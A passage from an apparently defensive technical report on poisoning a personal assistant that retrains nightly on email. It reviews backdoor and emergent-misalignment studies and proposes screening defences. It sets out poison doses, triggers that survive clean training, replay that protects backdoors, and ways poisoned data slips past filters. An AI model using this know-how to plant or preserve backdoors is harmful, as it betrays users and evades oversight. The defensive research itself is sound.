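Syros and colleagues tested two amounts of poison, with poisoned records equal to 25 or 50 percent of the number of clean ones. They also added a clean twin of each poisoned record, to teach the model to stay harmless without the trigger, so poison made up about 17 or 25 percent of all the training data. On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded at least 86 percent of the time with either amount. The amount mattered more in five unfamiliar code repositories, where success ranged from 33 to 63 percent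 with the smaller amount and from 84 to 95 percent with the larger.

The attack took hundreds of poisoned records, whereas simple insertions take ten. It also depended on details that an outsider can't normally control. Each poisoned record included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, success in unfamiliar repositories fell from 84–95 percent to at most 1 percent. The attacker also ran the whole training process and distributed the finished model. The result shows a serious risk from downloaded models and adapters, but it is much weaker evidence of risk from a stranger who can only send email.

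In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker less control, with no direct access to the dataset. Developers often record a strong model working on websites or with software tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. The researchers hid instructions and a trigger in some of the pages and tool outputs that the strong model read. The strong model followed the hidden instructions, and the cheaper model trained on its recorded actions learned to leak private data when it met the trigger. This is direct experimental evidence that a prompt injection can reach a model's weights by the route Lin and colleagues had proposed.

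The poisoned samples made up 200 of the 4,000 training samples in the customer-service version and 1,242 of 54,000 in the web-browsing version. Boisvert and colleagues also tested attackers who supply poisoned recordings or a poisoned base model. They report that all three attacks were effective, and that a small number of poisoned demonstrations can lead an agent to leak confidential information with over 80 percent success. An assistant that trains on its own records of reading web pages has much the same design, except that it is its own teacher.

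### A general change of character

Training on a narrow kind of bad example can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, for example saying that AI should rule over people, while the original model gave no such answers. The same code did not have this effect when the requests explained that it was for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the answers mattered as well as their content.

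The training set was large, and every example in it was bad. With only 500 different examples, the effect was much weaker, even after the same number of training steps. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The effect appeared in models as small as half a billion weights and with a very small adapter, and some models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) mixed good and bad advice, and found that roughly a quarter to three quarters of it had to be bad, depending on the subject, before the wider change appeared. At a quarter, an attacker would have to supply 75 of the example assistant's 300 daily items, which its owner would probably notice. The praise that taught agents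 to carry out unauthorised tasks is a more realistic way for an assistant's general habits to get worse.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a trait can pass between models through data that doesn't mention it. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. After training on 10,000 of these lists, a second copy of the same base model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Misaligned behaviour also passed through filtered numbers. The main limit is that both models generally had to start from the same weights. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) also found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect.

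A stranger would find this hard to exploit by email, because he would need thousands of items from a model that shares the assistant's base. But an assistant that trains on its own past answers is already learning from a model with the same base. If an earlier update poisoned it, the harmless-looking answers it has written since might carry some of the change into the next update. Liang and colleagues found that little poison spread through model-written data, but their experiment counted only visible poison and would not have detected this effect.

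### What these amounts mean for 300 items a day

The example assistant takes in 9,000 items in 30 days. An attacker would have to send about eight items a day for 250 of them to be his, or 2.8 percent of the total. His share of the tokens would be higher if his items were as long as the poisoned documents in the pre-training experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. If the assistant's other items averaged 300 tokens, he would supply about 14 percent of the text, compared with 0.00016 percent for the largest model in that experiment.

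The next table converts the other doses in the same way, assuming that each item becomes one training example.

| Change | Poisoned examples in the experiment | Success | Items a day over 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen word in one kind of task | 10 | 39% on average | 1 every 3 days |
| Product recommendation through altered reasoning | 10 | 69–79% | 1 every 3 days |
| Answers in German after a trigger | 50–90 | Over 80% | 2–3 |
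| Harmful command in an unfamiliar code repository | About 600 | 33–63% | 20 |
| The same, with more poison | About 1,200 | 84–95% | 40 |
| Hostile answers on unrelated subjects | 6,000 | About 20% | 200 |

A stranger who sends the assistant one poisoned item a day will have sent ten after ten days, when a saved version of the assistant from before the first item still exists. At the same pace, 250 items would take more than eight months. Small doses are therefore the most worrying, and the table could overestimate or underestimate their effects.

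The experiments trained on each example more times than a nightly update might. Sun and colleagues went through their data six times, and Chaudhari and colleagues three times. In the latter study, attack success rose steeply with each pass until it levelled off after three or four. An assistant that trains only once on each item would probably need more poison, unless replay brings the same items back on later nights.

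The learning rate also matters, which complicates the comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found a mean success rate of 43.1 percent with adapters and 4.7 percent when they trained all the weights. They suggest that an adapter concentrates the poison in a small set of weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters, which could explain a good part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that adapters are inherently nine times as easy to poison.

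In most of these experiments the attacker wrote complete training examples, each with a request and the response he wanted, but an email contains no response from the assistant. Sun and colleagues found that computing the loss on the request as well as the answer reduced the attack's success from 38.6 to 17.7 percent, which suggests that training on whole documents weakens an attack. Rewriting the text before training can help or hinder the attacker. A summary may drop the repeated mentions that made poisoned poems effective, while writing ten question-and-answer pairs from one email would turn it into ten poisoned examples. But those ten would fall into very few gradient steps, and the tests with crowded batches suggest that they would then have less effect than ten emails spread over ten nights.

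These results may also not carry over to larger base models. The largest open model in these studies had 32 billion weights, and many had fewer than 10 billion. Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the success of poisoning, while Chaudhari and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Neither result suggests that a much larger base model would be safe.

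None of these studies tested an attack through a real personal inbox. The two closest experiments are by Boisvert and colleagues, who used poisoned pages from simulated websites, and by Feng and colleagues, whose attacker typed every message himself. An email attack also has to get past the spam filter, survive conversion into training examples and compete with the owner's messages, and none of these experiments combines those steps.

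A developer can measure how much poisoned text it takes to change a particular assistant without waiting for such a study. The developer could send a separate copy of the system emails that encourage a harmless, made-up habit, such as closing every reply about invoices with a certain phrase. Running the normal nightly process with 10, 30, 100 and 300 of these emails, spread over a simulated month, would show how many it takes for the habit to appear. The test should include one habit that honest items contradict and one that they never mention, because the number of emails needed may be very different for the two.

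## Testing whether a planted behaviour survives later updates

An assistant that trains every night keeps training after someone has poisoned it, and the ordinary items it trains on over the following weeks may gradually remove the planted behaviour or leave it intact. Blocking the sender may be enough if the behaviour fades within days, but a behaviour that lasts for months will still be present after the 14 saved versions that the example assistant keeps have all been replaced.

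Planted behaviours may fade during later updates, since catastrophic forgetting affects them as well as useful ones. But clean data almost never contain the trigger, and the assistant's owner can't write examples that correct a behaviour she has never seen. Later training can therefore affect the behaviour only by changing weights that it shares with ordinary tasks.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate this effect for a single gradient step. Let b be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants after the trigger, and let c be the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean step then changes the backdoor's loss by about

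−learning rate × (b · c)

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, the gradient of the backdoor's loss is b = (1, 0), and c is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If c = (0, 2), a training step on clean data changes only the second weight and leaves the backdoor unchanged. If c = (−0.5, 2), the step raises the backdoor's loss by 0.05, which weakens the backdoor. If c = (0.5, 2), the step lowers that loss by 0.05, which strengthens the backdoor even though its trigger appears nowhere in the clean data.

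Persistence is the attack success rate after later clean updates divided by the rate just after planting. Suppose a seller has taught the example assistant to recommend his hotel. In a test of 50 travel questions, it does so 40 times just after planting (80 percent) and 20 times after 14 nights of clean updates (40 percent). Persistence over those 14 nights is 40/80, or 50 percent. If the rate kept falling by about 5 percent of its value each night, the assistant would still recommend the hotel in 18 percent of answers after 30 nights. The ratio can mislead on its own, because a backdoor that works 5 percent of the time both before and after the clean updates has a persistence of 100 percent.

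### Two rounds of clean training in small models

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, followed backdoors through two rounds of later training in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models first learned to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and 40 percent of the training data taught them to refuse to answer after a trigger. The clean-up round then trained them on clean examples of the same task. The second round trained them on mathematics and programming, and in the two larger models also replayed 2,000 clean examples of the original task.

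The table compares four ways of planting the backdoor. Each cell gives the attack success rate, in percent, just after planting, after the clean-up, and after the second round.

| Backdoor | Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | LLaMA, 1 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare words as the trigger | 100, 70, under 30 | 87, 4, 2 | 46, 0, 0 |
| Trigger chosen to work well at once | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 77, 29 | 100, 4, 17 |
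| Direct edit of the weights, with no poisoned data | 69, 48, 51 | 49, 53, 55 | 53, 54, 52 |
| Trigger chosen to agree with the clean task | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The simple backdoors in the first row mostly disappeared, even though the clean-up data never contained the trigger. A backdoor's success rate just after planting poorly predicted whether it would last. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, two backdoors started at 100 percent, and the clean-up cut one to 4 percent but left the other unchanged. The weakened backdoor then rose to 17 percent during training on mathematics and code, so a low success rate after one update doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone.

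The backdoors in the last row depend on the third case in the two-weight example. The attacker looks for a trigger that makes learning the backdoor change the model's weights in a similar direction to learning the honest task. Later training that improves the honest task then tends to support the backdoor too. Cui and colleagues measured this similarity by the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.60 for the specially chosen trigger and 0.20 for the rare words.

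This explanation is only rough. A cosine of 0.20 is positive, so the one-step estimate would predict that clean training slightly strengthens the simple backdoor, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent. Cui and colleagues took these gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text rather than its weights, and the agreement between the gradients can also change over many training steps.

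The method's near-perfect persistence has not carried over to a larger model doing harder work. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to a coding agent with seven billion parameters, 52 percent of attacks still succeeded after clean fine-tuning, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary backdoor.

### Replay can protect a backdoor too

Replay doesn't distinguish between skills the owner wants and behaviours an attacker planted. Cui and colleagues ran the second round on the 1.5-billion-weight model in three ways, starting each time from the backdoor designed to last:

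| Second round of training | Attack success | Accuracy on the original task | Accuracy on programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

The replayed examples contained neither the trigger nor the attacker's answer, yet replaying them kept the backdoor at full strength. This is probably because they kept the model practising the original task, and the attacker had chosen the trigger so that practising that task would support the backdoor. Freezing part of the model also preserved both the original task and the backdoor, but left the model poor at programming.

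Replay may not always help an attacker. The clean-up round also used clean examples of the original task, and it destroyed the simple backdoor in the same model. Clean replay of that task could therefore erase one backdoor and preserve another, depending on how the gradients agree. Cui and colleagues compared results with and without replay on only one model and one kind of backdoor, so there is no published figure for replay's effect on the simple kind, which is closer to what a stranger could plant by email.

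Deleting poisoned items from the replay store stops the assistant from training on them again, but clean examples can still protect the planted behaviour.

Instead of storing old data, some newer methods have the model write its own replay text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) does this without any prompt. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), such text also reduced forgetting on tasks that nobody had listed for protection. A planted behaviour is also an unlisted task, so this kind of replay might protect a backdoor, but neither paper tested one.

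### Weights that later training leaves alone

In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a central server. An attacker who controls a few devices can send harmful changes, but changes from other people's devices overwrite them after the attacker leaves. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) made the harmful changes last longer by restricting them to weights that honest devices rarely change much.

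Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The ordinary backdoor fell below 50 percent success 11 rounds after the attacker stopped and reached zero after 24. The Neurotoxin version stayed above 50 percent for 67 rounds. The researchers call the number of rounds a backdoor stays above a chosen success rate its lifespan. Lifespan is often easier to use than persistence, because it is a length of time that an operator can compare with how long they keep old versions of the model.

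Common triggers faded faster. With an ordinary backdoor, a three-word trigger had a lifespan of 78 rounds, a two-word trigger 54 and a single common word 32. This fits the idea that clean data protect a model in the situations they cover, since honest users type a common word in many contexts, and their data contradict the behaviour the attacker planted.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, applied a similar idea to models that learn a series of five or ten tasks. Most were small image classifiers, which they trained with six methods for preventing forgetting. In one demonstration, three older backdoors planted during the first task failed after two or three more tasks. Guo and colleagues instead placed the backdoor in weights important to the first task, which later tasks changed little. In one test, these weights changed by 0.05 on average,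 compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen weights.

Their version succeeded about 90 percent of the time on average and never less than 82 percent in the main tests. The replay-based methods made almost no difference. In one type of network, success averaged 90.7 percent with them and 90.6 percent with the other methods. In the only test on text, a version of the language model BERT sorted newsgroup messages by subject, and a sports star's name made it misfile messages about hockey. Success averaged 93 percent over ten tasks and was 85 percent on the last.

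Guo and colleagues give their attacker far more influence than an outsider who can only send emails to an assistant would have, though they describe it as minimal. In one version of the attack, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss. In the other, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task and chooses which weights carry the backdoor.

### From poisoned pre-training to a finished assistant

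The best-known work on persistence in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. Some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

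Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pointed out that the attacker in *Sleeper Agents* fine-tuned the model on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training, which few real attackers could do. They instead poisoned the pre-training data, replacing 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, and then trained the models as chatbots on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100 percent of answers. Another made it repeat private text from its context, and the third biased its comparisons between products or facts without needing a trigger.

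The fourth attack, meant to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, did not survive, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Clean safety training covers harmful requests directly, so it may have counteracted this attack more than the others. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models, which had up to seven billion weights and relatively little pre-training, may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

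Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended this work to agents that type commands into a computer. They again poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models on clean examples, preferences and programming tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which gives higher success rates than a single attempt would.

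| Four-billion-weight model, after all clean training | Poison states the rule as a fact | Poison shows conversations in which the agent follows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary folder name as the trigger | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string as the trigger | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The planted behaviour lasted much better when documents stated the rule than when they demonstrated it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. This is a concern for an assistant that trains on documents, because an email can easily state a rule as a fact, such as that a certain supplier's invoices need no check, but it can't normally contain the assistant's own response. Model size also mattered. The attack in the table's first cell had a success rate of 13.1 percent in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9 percent in one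 with 1.7 billion.

The attacker in these two pre-training studies supplied only text, but a lot of it, since a share of 0.1 percent was 100 million tokens. In a single run where Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned data for the rare string to 2,500 documents, 1.4 percent of attacks still worked after all the clean training.

### Longer clean training on coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a developer downloads the model and trains it further as a coding agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when a code comment contained a trigger. The developer first trained the model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean records of solved tasks, then for 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Before this training, an ordinary backdoor worked 100 percent of the time in all three models. A strengthened version received extra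 training before release to make the backdoor more reliable and more compatible with clean training.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after clean records | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after clean records | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

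Reinforcement learning removed almost none of the backdoor's remaining success. However, it ran for a twentieth as many steps at a learning rate about 100 times lower, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning is inherently less effective at removing backdoors.

Another 3,100 steps of training on the same clean records lowered the seven-billion-weight model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent. A similar number of further steps on records the model had never seen then lowered it to 2 percent. Unlike the earlier records, the new ones came from failed attempts at tasks, so Zhan and colleagues can't attribute the drop to novelty alone. Still, an assistant gets new mail every day, which may weaken a backdoor faster than repeating the same examples would.

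The choice of data had a large effect on persistence. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's data overlapped slightly, and the ordinary backdoor kept a 49 percent success rate in the smallest model instead of 8 percent. Persistence on one dataset is therefore a weak basis for predicting persistence on another.

Later training can also make a backdoor's trigger set off a different behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a backdoor in an eight-billion-weight agent and then trained the agent on a second, known trigger and behaviour. Over 115 runs, this erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or in part, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Testing only for the original behaviour would miss these redirected backdoors and count them as erased.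 Huang and colleagues did this as a step towards removing backdoors deliberately, but an assistant that learns new habits from its owner might redirect an old trigger by accident.

### What these results imply for a stranger's emails

Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who can add training data from those who can edit weights, distribute adapters or use a fine-tuning service. In most of the persistence experiments, the attacker controlled the model itself or part of its training. The attacker could examine gradients to choose a trigger, keep training until the backdoor was strong, and release the model only when the backdoor worked. These results apply directly to an operator who downloads a base model or an adapter from a stranger, but an attacker who can only send emails has to guess what the assistant will learn from them.

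Published attacks also don't always work on other models. When Li and colleagues tested attacks under common conditions, direct edits to the weights lost much of their effect on newer open models. Backdoors that had reportedly spread from one language to another in larger models failed entirely in models of one to four billion weights.

But the email sender has an advantage that most of these attackers lacked: he can keep writing. Suppose the assistant loses 5 percent of a planted habit every night, and each night's poisoned email adds two percentage points to the attack success rate. The rate then settles where losses and gains are equal:

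0.05 × rate = 2 points, so rate = 40 percent

After the owner blocks the sender, the rate would fall to about 20 percent in 14 nights. These figures are invented, and real learning is less regular, but they illustrate why fast forgetting is not enough protection while the poison keeps arriving. How long the planted behaviour lasts becomes important once the poison stops.

These experiments also used a lot of clean training compared with what one person's assistant receives. Cui and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 clean examples, counting repeats, which is 50 nights' worth at 300 items a night. Zhan and colleagues used 24,000, or 80 nights' worth, and their examples were long coding sessions. A simple backdoor that disappears after that much training may still be active on night 14, when the example assistant deletes its last version from before the attack.

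None of these experiments trained one small adapter every night on a person's mail. Later updates to an adapter all change the same few weights, so they may leave fewer weights undisturbed where a backdoor could survive. But an owner's mail is repetitive, and the tests with repeated coding records suggest that training on familiar data removes little of the backdoor.

### A decay test

A developer can test whether a planted behaviour lasts by using a copy of the system and the same made-up habit as in the test of how much poison is needed, which is closing replies about invoices with a certain phrase. The developer should start with a dose that reliably produces the habit, then stop the poisoned emails and run the normal nightly updates on simulated clean mail for at least 60 nights. Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar test for pre-training, in which developers would deliberately plant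 harmless backdoors to learn when attacks last.

Four copies of the assistant are enough to separate the effects of replay:

| Copy | Planted habit | Replay | Poisoned emails in the replay store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Off | None |
| B | Yes | On | Deleted after planting |
| C | Yes | On | Left in |
| D | No | On | None |

Copies A, B and C should start from the same poisoned adapter and receive the same new mail in the same order. If the habit lasts longer in B than in A, replaying clean data protects it. If it lasts longer in C than in B, the replay store is planting it again. Copy D shows how often the phrase appears by chance. *Forgetting in Language Models* lists model capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates in both pre-training and fine-tuning among the factors that affect forgetting, so these must be the same in every copy. Replay also adds gradient steps,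 so the developer should give copy A extra clean items it has not seen before, so that it trains for as many steps as the others.

The developer tests each copy before the first clean night and again after nights 1, 3, 7, 14, 30 and 60. Every test should use the same 200 questions about invoices and 200 about other subjects, all kept out of the training data. If the phrase appears in 160 of the invoice replies at the start and 72 after night 14, the rates are 80 and 36 percent, and persistence is 45 percent. If none of the 200 replies contains the phrase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

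The developer should also record the probability that the model gives the phrase, because it can fall far before the replies change. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoor strength of this kind predicted survival. When they varied strength while holding agreement with the clean task roughly constant, the weakest backdoors kept 23 percent success after clean training and the strongest kept up to 95 percent. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, in case the planted behaviour has changed into a different one.

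The test needs more than one habit, because the type of trigger and the form of the poison made a large difference in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. A second habit could depend on a made-up project name that never occurs in clean mail. Each habit could also be planted in two versions, one stated as a rule in the emails and one shown only through examples. Running everything with three random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance. If any version of a habit still appears in a substantial share of replies on night 14, then 14 saved versions are too few for this assistant. A habit that fades sooner is weaker evidence of safety, because the test used ordinary emails and a determined attacker may find wording that lasts longer.

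## Screening data before the model learns from it

A planted habit can outlast all 14 versions that the example assistant keeps, so it is easiest to stop a poisoned item before any update trains on it. A developer can screen items by source, by how many came from the same source, and by content. Checks on source and quantity should run first because they work even when nobody can tell that an item is poisoned.

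### Provenance

A useful provenance record holds a fingerprint of the text, the time it arrived, the account it came from and how the system verified that account. If a model wrote the text, the record also lists every item in the model's context. OWASP recommends tracking how data was transformed as well as where it came from.

Provenance records don't stop any attack by themselves, but tiers, caps and later deletion all depend on them. They take little storage. At a few kilobytes per item, 300 items a day need about a megabyte. Most of the effort is in engineering, since every program that copies or rewrites text has to pass the record along.

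An attacker can respond by getting his text sent under someone else's name. Checking the cryptographic signature that many mail services attach will expose some forged senders, but it doesn't help if the attacker has broken into a colleague's mailbox or persuaded the colleague to forward the attacker's text. Dates can also be faked. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) builds a defence on the assumption that attackers can choose when to send data but can't set its recorded date. This holds if the system records when an email arrived, but not if it copies the date from the header, which the sender writes.

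### Trust tiers

The developer can then give each group of sources its own rule. For the example assistant's 300 daily items, one reasonable policy would be:

| Least trusted person whose text the item could contain | Items a day | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner | 40 | Train the next night |
| A colleague | 103 | Train the next night, with a cap per person |
| A known outside contact | 35 | Hold for 14 days, with a lower cap |
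| Anyone | 122 | Don't train |

Under this policy, the assistant never trains on a stranger's daily email. The policy excludes 41 percent of the training items, but the assistant can still read them when it answers a question. This is probably worthwhile for a personal assistant, because the owner's requests and corrections are better evidence of her preferences than the web pages she visits.

The attacker's obvious response is to become a known contact. A sender shouldn't gain trust just by writing often, since an attacker controls how often he writes. The owner's replies over several weeks are better evidence, though a skilled fraudster can get those too. The attacker can also get the owner to paste text from him into a conversation, so pasted text should keep the tier of its original source.

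### Caps on each sender

Some developers will want to train on strangers' text anyway, and even trusted accounts get hacked. A cap limits how much one sender can contribute to an update or over a longer period. In the earlier example, a stranger sent 14 emails in two weeks about a supplier who had sent five, so 74 percent of the new emails about the supplier came from him. If the assistant trains on at most two emails a week from any unfamiliar sender, only four of the stranger's emails count, and his share falls to four of nine, or 44 percent. In the simplified model of contradictory facts, the assistant would then favour the supplier's true account number over the stranger's false one.

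The cap should cover tokens as well as items, because a few very long messages can outweigh all the others, as happened in the dictionary attacks on SpamBayes. It should also count an item again each time it is replayed in training. The drawback is that the assistant learns more slowly from a new contact who writes a lot for honest reasons.

An attacker can respond by using more addresses. With three, this stranger would account for 12 of 17 emails, or 71 percent. A cap per domain limits addresses at a domain he owns, but it makes little sense for a free mail service with millions of honest users. The developer therefore also needs a combined cap on emails from all unfamiliar senders. Many fake senders could then crowd honest strangers out of the training data, but that does less harm than training on all the fake senders' emails.

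### Near-duplicates

Software can find near-duplicates by splitting each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number that appear in either. If two emails have 100 runs each and share 90, the result is 90/110, or 0.82, and a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would remove one of them. Comparing 300 new items with 4,200 from the past two weeks takes about 1.3 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish overnight.

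This stops mass mailings and keeps an email from counting again each time the assistant retrieves it. Experiments on how easily people can extract training text from a model show that repetition matters a good deal. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one model, limiting the size of each example's gradient raised from 10 to 50 the number of repetitions needed to reach a set level of extraction.

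Filtering out near-duplicate messages also removes some useful data. For example, two invoices may differ only in an amount, and that amount may be what the assistant should learn. An attacker can also have a language model reword each message, so the filter mainly stops attacks that reuse the same wording.

### Delay

Holding text from new sources for two weeks gives other people time to report a phishing campaign, revert a vandalised page or close a fraudulent account. It also lets software examine a sender's 14 emails together instead of one at a time, which makes a campaign easier to recognise. Wang and Feizi suggest that detection in general benefits in a similar way. The hold doesn't use up any of the saved versions, because training hasn't started yet.

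Holding data for two weeks before training on it helps against attacks that someone will notice in that time, but a message that looks harmless when it arrives will probably still look harmless two weeks later. A patient attacker can also allow for the delay by starting two weeks earlier. The delay will make the assistant slow to learn about a new project or client, so the developer may want to exempt the owner's own messages.

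### Content filters and the base rate

Content filters try to recognise poisoned text, and even an accurate one will mostly flag honest items, because poison is rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of the example assistant's items are poisoned, and a filter catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest items. In ten days the assistant takes in 3 poisoned items and 2,997 honest ones. The filter flags 2.7 of the poisoned items on average and about 30 of the honest ones:

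share of flagged items that are poisoned = 2.7 / (2.7 + 30) ≈ 8 percent

An owner who reviewed three flagged items a day would find a poisoned one about every four days, and would probably soon stop reading carefully. Even if a stranger sent one poisoned email every day, only 23 percent of the flagged items would be poisoned.

Low precision matters less if software drops flagged items automatically, since losing 1 percent of honest data does little harm on average. But a filter that flags unusual text will tend to drop honest emails about rare subjects, and the model needs those emails to protect it on those subjects. If the filter dropped three of the supplier's five emails and let through all four of the capped stranger's, the stranger's share would rise from 44 to 67 percent.

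Recent tests suggest that 90 percent detection is optimistic. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes examples that make a model more likely to reveal other users' training questions. In one model, 50 such examples raised the share of questions the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4 to 8.8 percent. They then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones and tried to detect the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors, each run on requests, on responses and on both together, and with a language model judge.

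| Filter | Text examined | Poisoned examples found | Flagged examples that were poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVDD | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD | Both | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE | Requests | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language model as judge | Both | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The other five combinations found none. Even the best result depends on poison making up 2 percent of the data. That combination's false alarm rate works out to about 1.3 percent, so if poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, only about 3 percent of the items it flagged would be poisoned.

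DATE's 40 percent detection rate is misleading. The attacker had reused a few templates, so when Furukawa and Oprea removed repeated text before the test, only about five distinct poisoned requests were left, judging by the figures. DATE found two of them. Removing near-duplicate requests might therefore have weakened this attack more than any of the filters did, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

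### Attackers who plan for the filter

Tests often overstate how well filters work because they use attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters that remove outliers from the training data of simple text classifiers. The filters measured an item's distance from the centre of its class, its position along the line between the two class centres, its distance from its nearest neighbours, its loss, and its fit to the main patterns in the data. All the older attacks tested failed against these filters. Attacks designed to evade the filters raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent, with 3 percent poisoned data.

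Koh and colleagues placed poisoned items close together to evade some filters. One filter scored each item by its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Six identical poisoned items each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they look normal to this filter. Removing near-duplicates first would catch exact copies, but not a looser cluster. For filters that small clusters couldn't evade, Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful items that would still pass. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure, which is far more than a stranger knows about someone's inbox. The attack is therefore a worst case, but it shows that poisoned items needn't look unusual.

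Poisoned examples don't necessarily have a high loss. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), they taught a language model to refuse requests, a behavior models learn easily. Dropping the half of the training data with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the poison, about as much as dropping half at random would.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target and trained other models on the rest. Word-frequency filters and a judge model caught every sample of a conventional backdoor but at most 6 percent of the remaining answers, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean data. The judge did no better even when given the target and the method.

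Rewriting every answer with another model didn't reliably help. After training on the rewritten data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 44 percent of tests, compared with 50 percent when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. The effect also passed between different model families, unlike the owl preference in earlier work on subliminal learning.

A stranger couldn't easily do this by email. Most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers, and success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The danger is greater for developers who buy or download training data, or who use a compromised model to write it. They need to know which model wrote the data, because they may not be able to detect the poisoning by reading it.

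### Reject On Negative Impact

A different kind of filter ignores how an item looks and measures what training on it does. Nelson and colleagues designed Reject On Negative Impact for SpamBayes. For each new email, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
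3. Count how many good test messages each filter recognises, and take the difference.
4. Repeat with five random draws, average the differences, and reject the email if the average loss is too large.

The training set is deliberately tiny because one email among 21 can visibly change the filter, while the effect of one among 10,000 would be too small to measure.

Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary attack, repeating each attack 15 times. Training on any attack email reduced the number of good messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the test set. Training on an ordinary spam message reduced it by no more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

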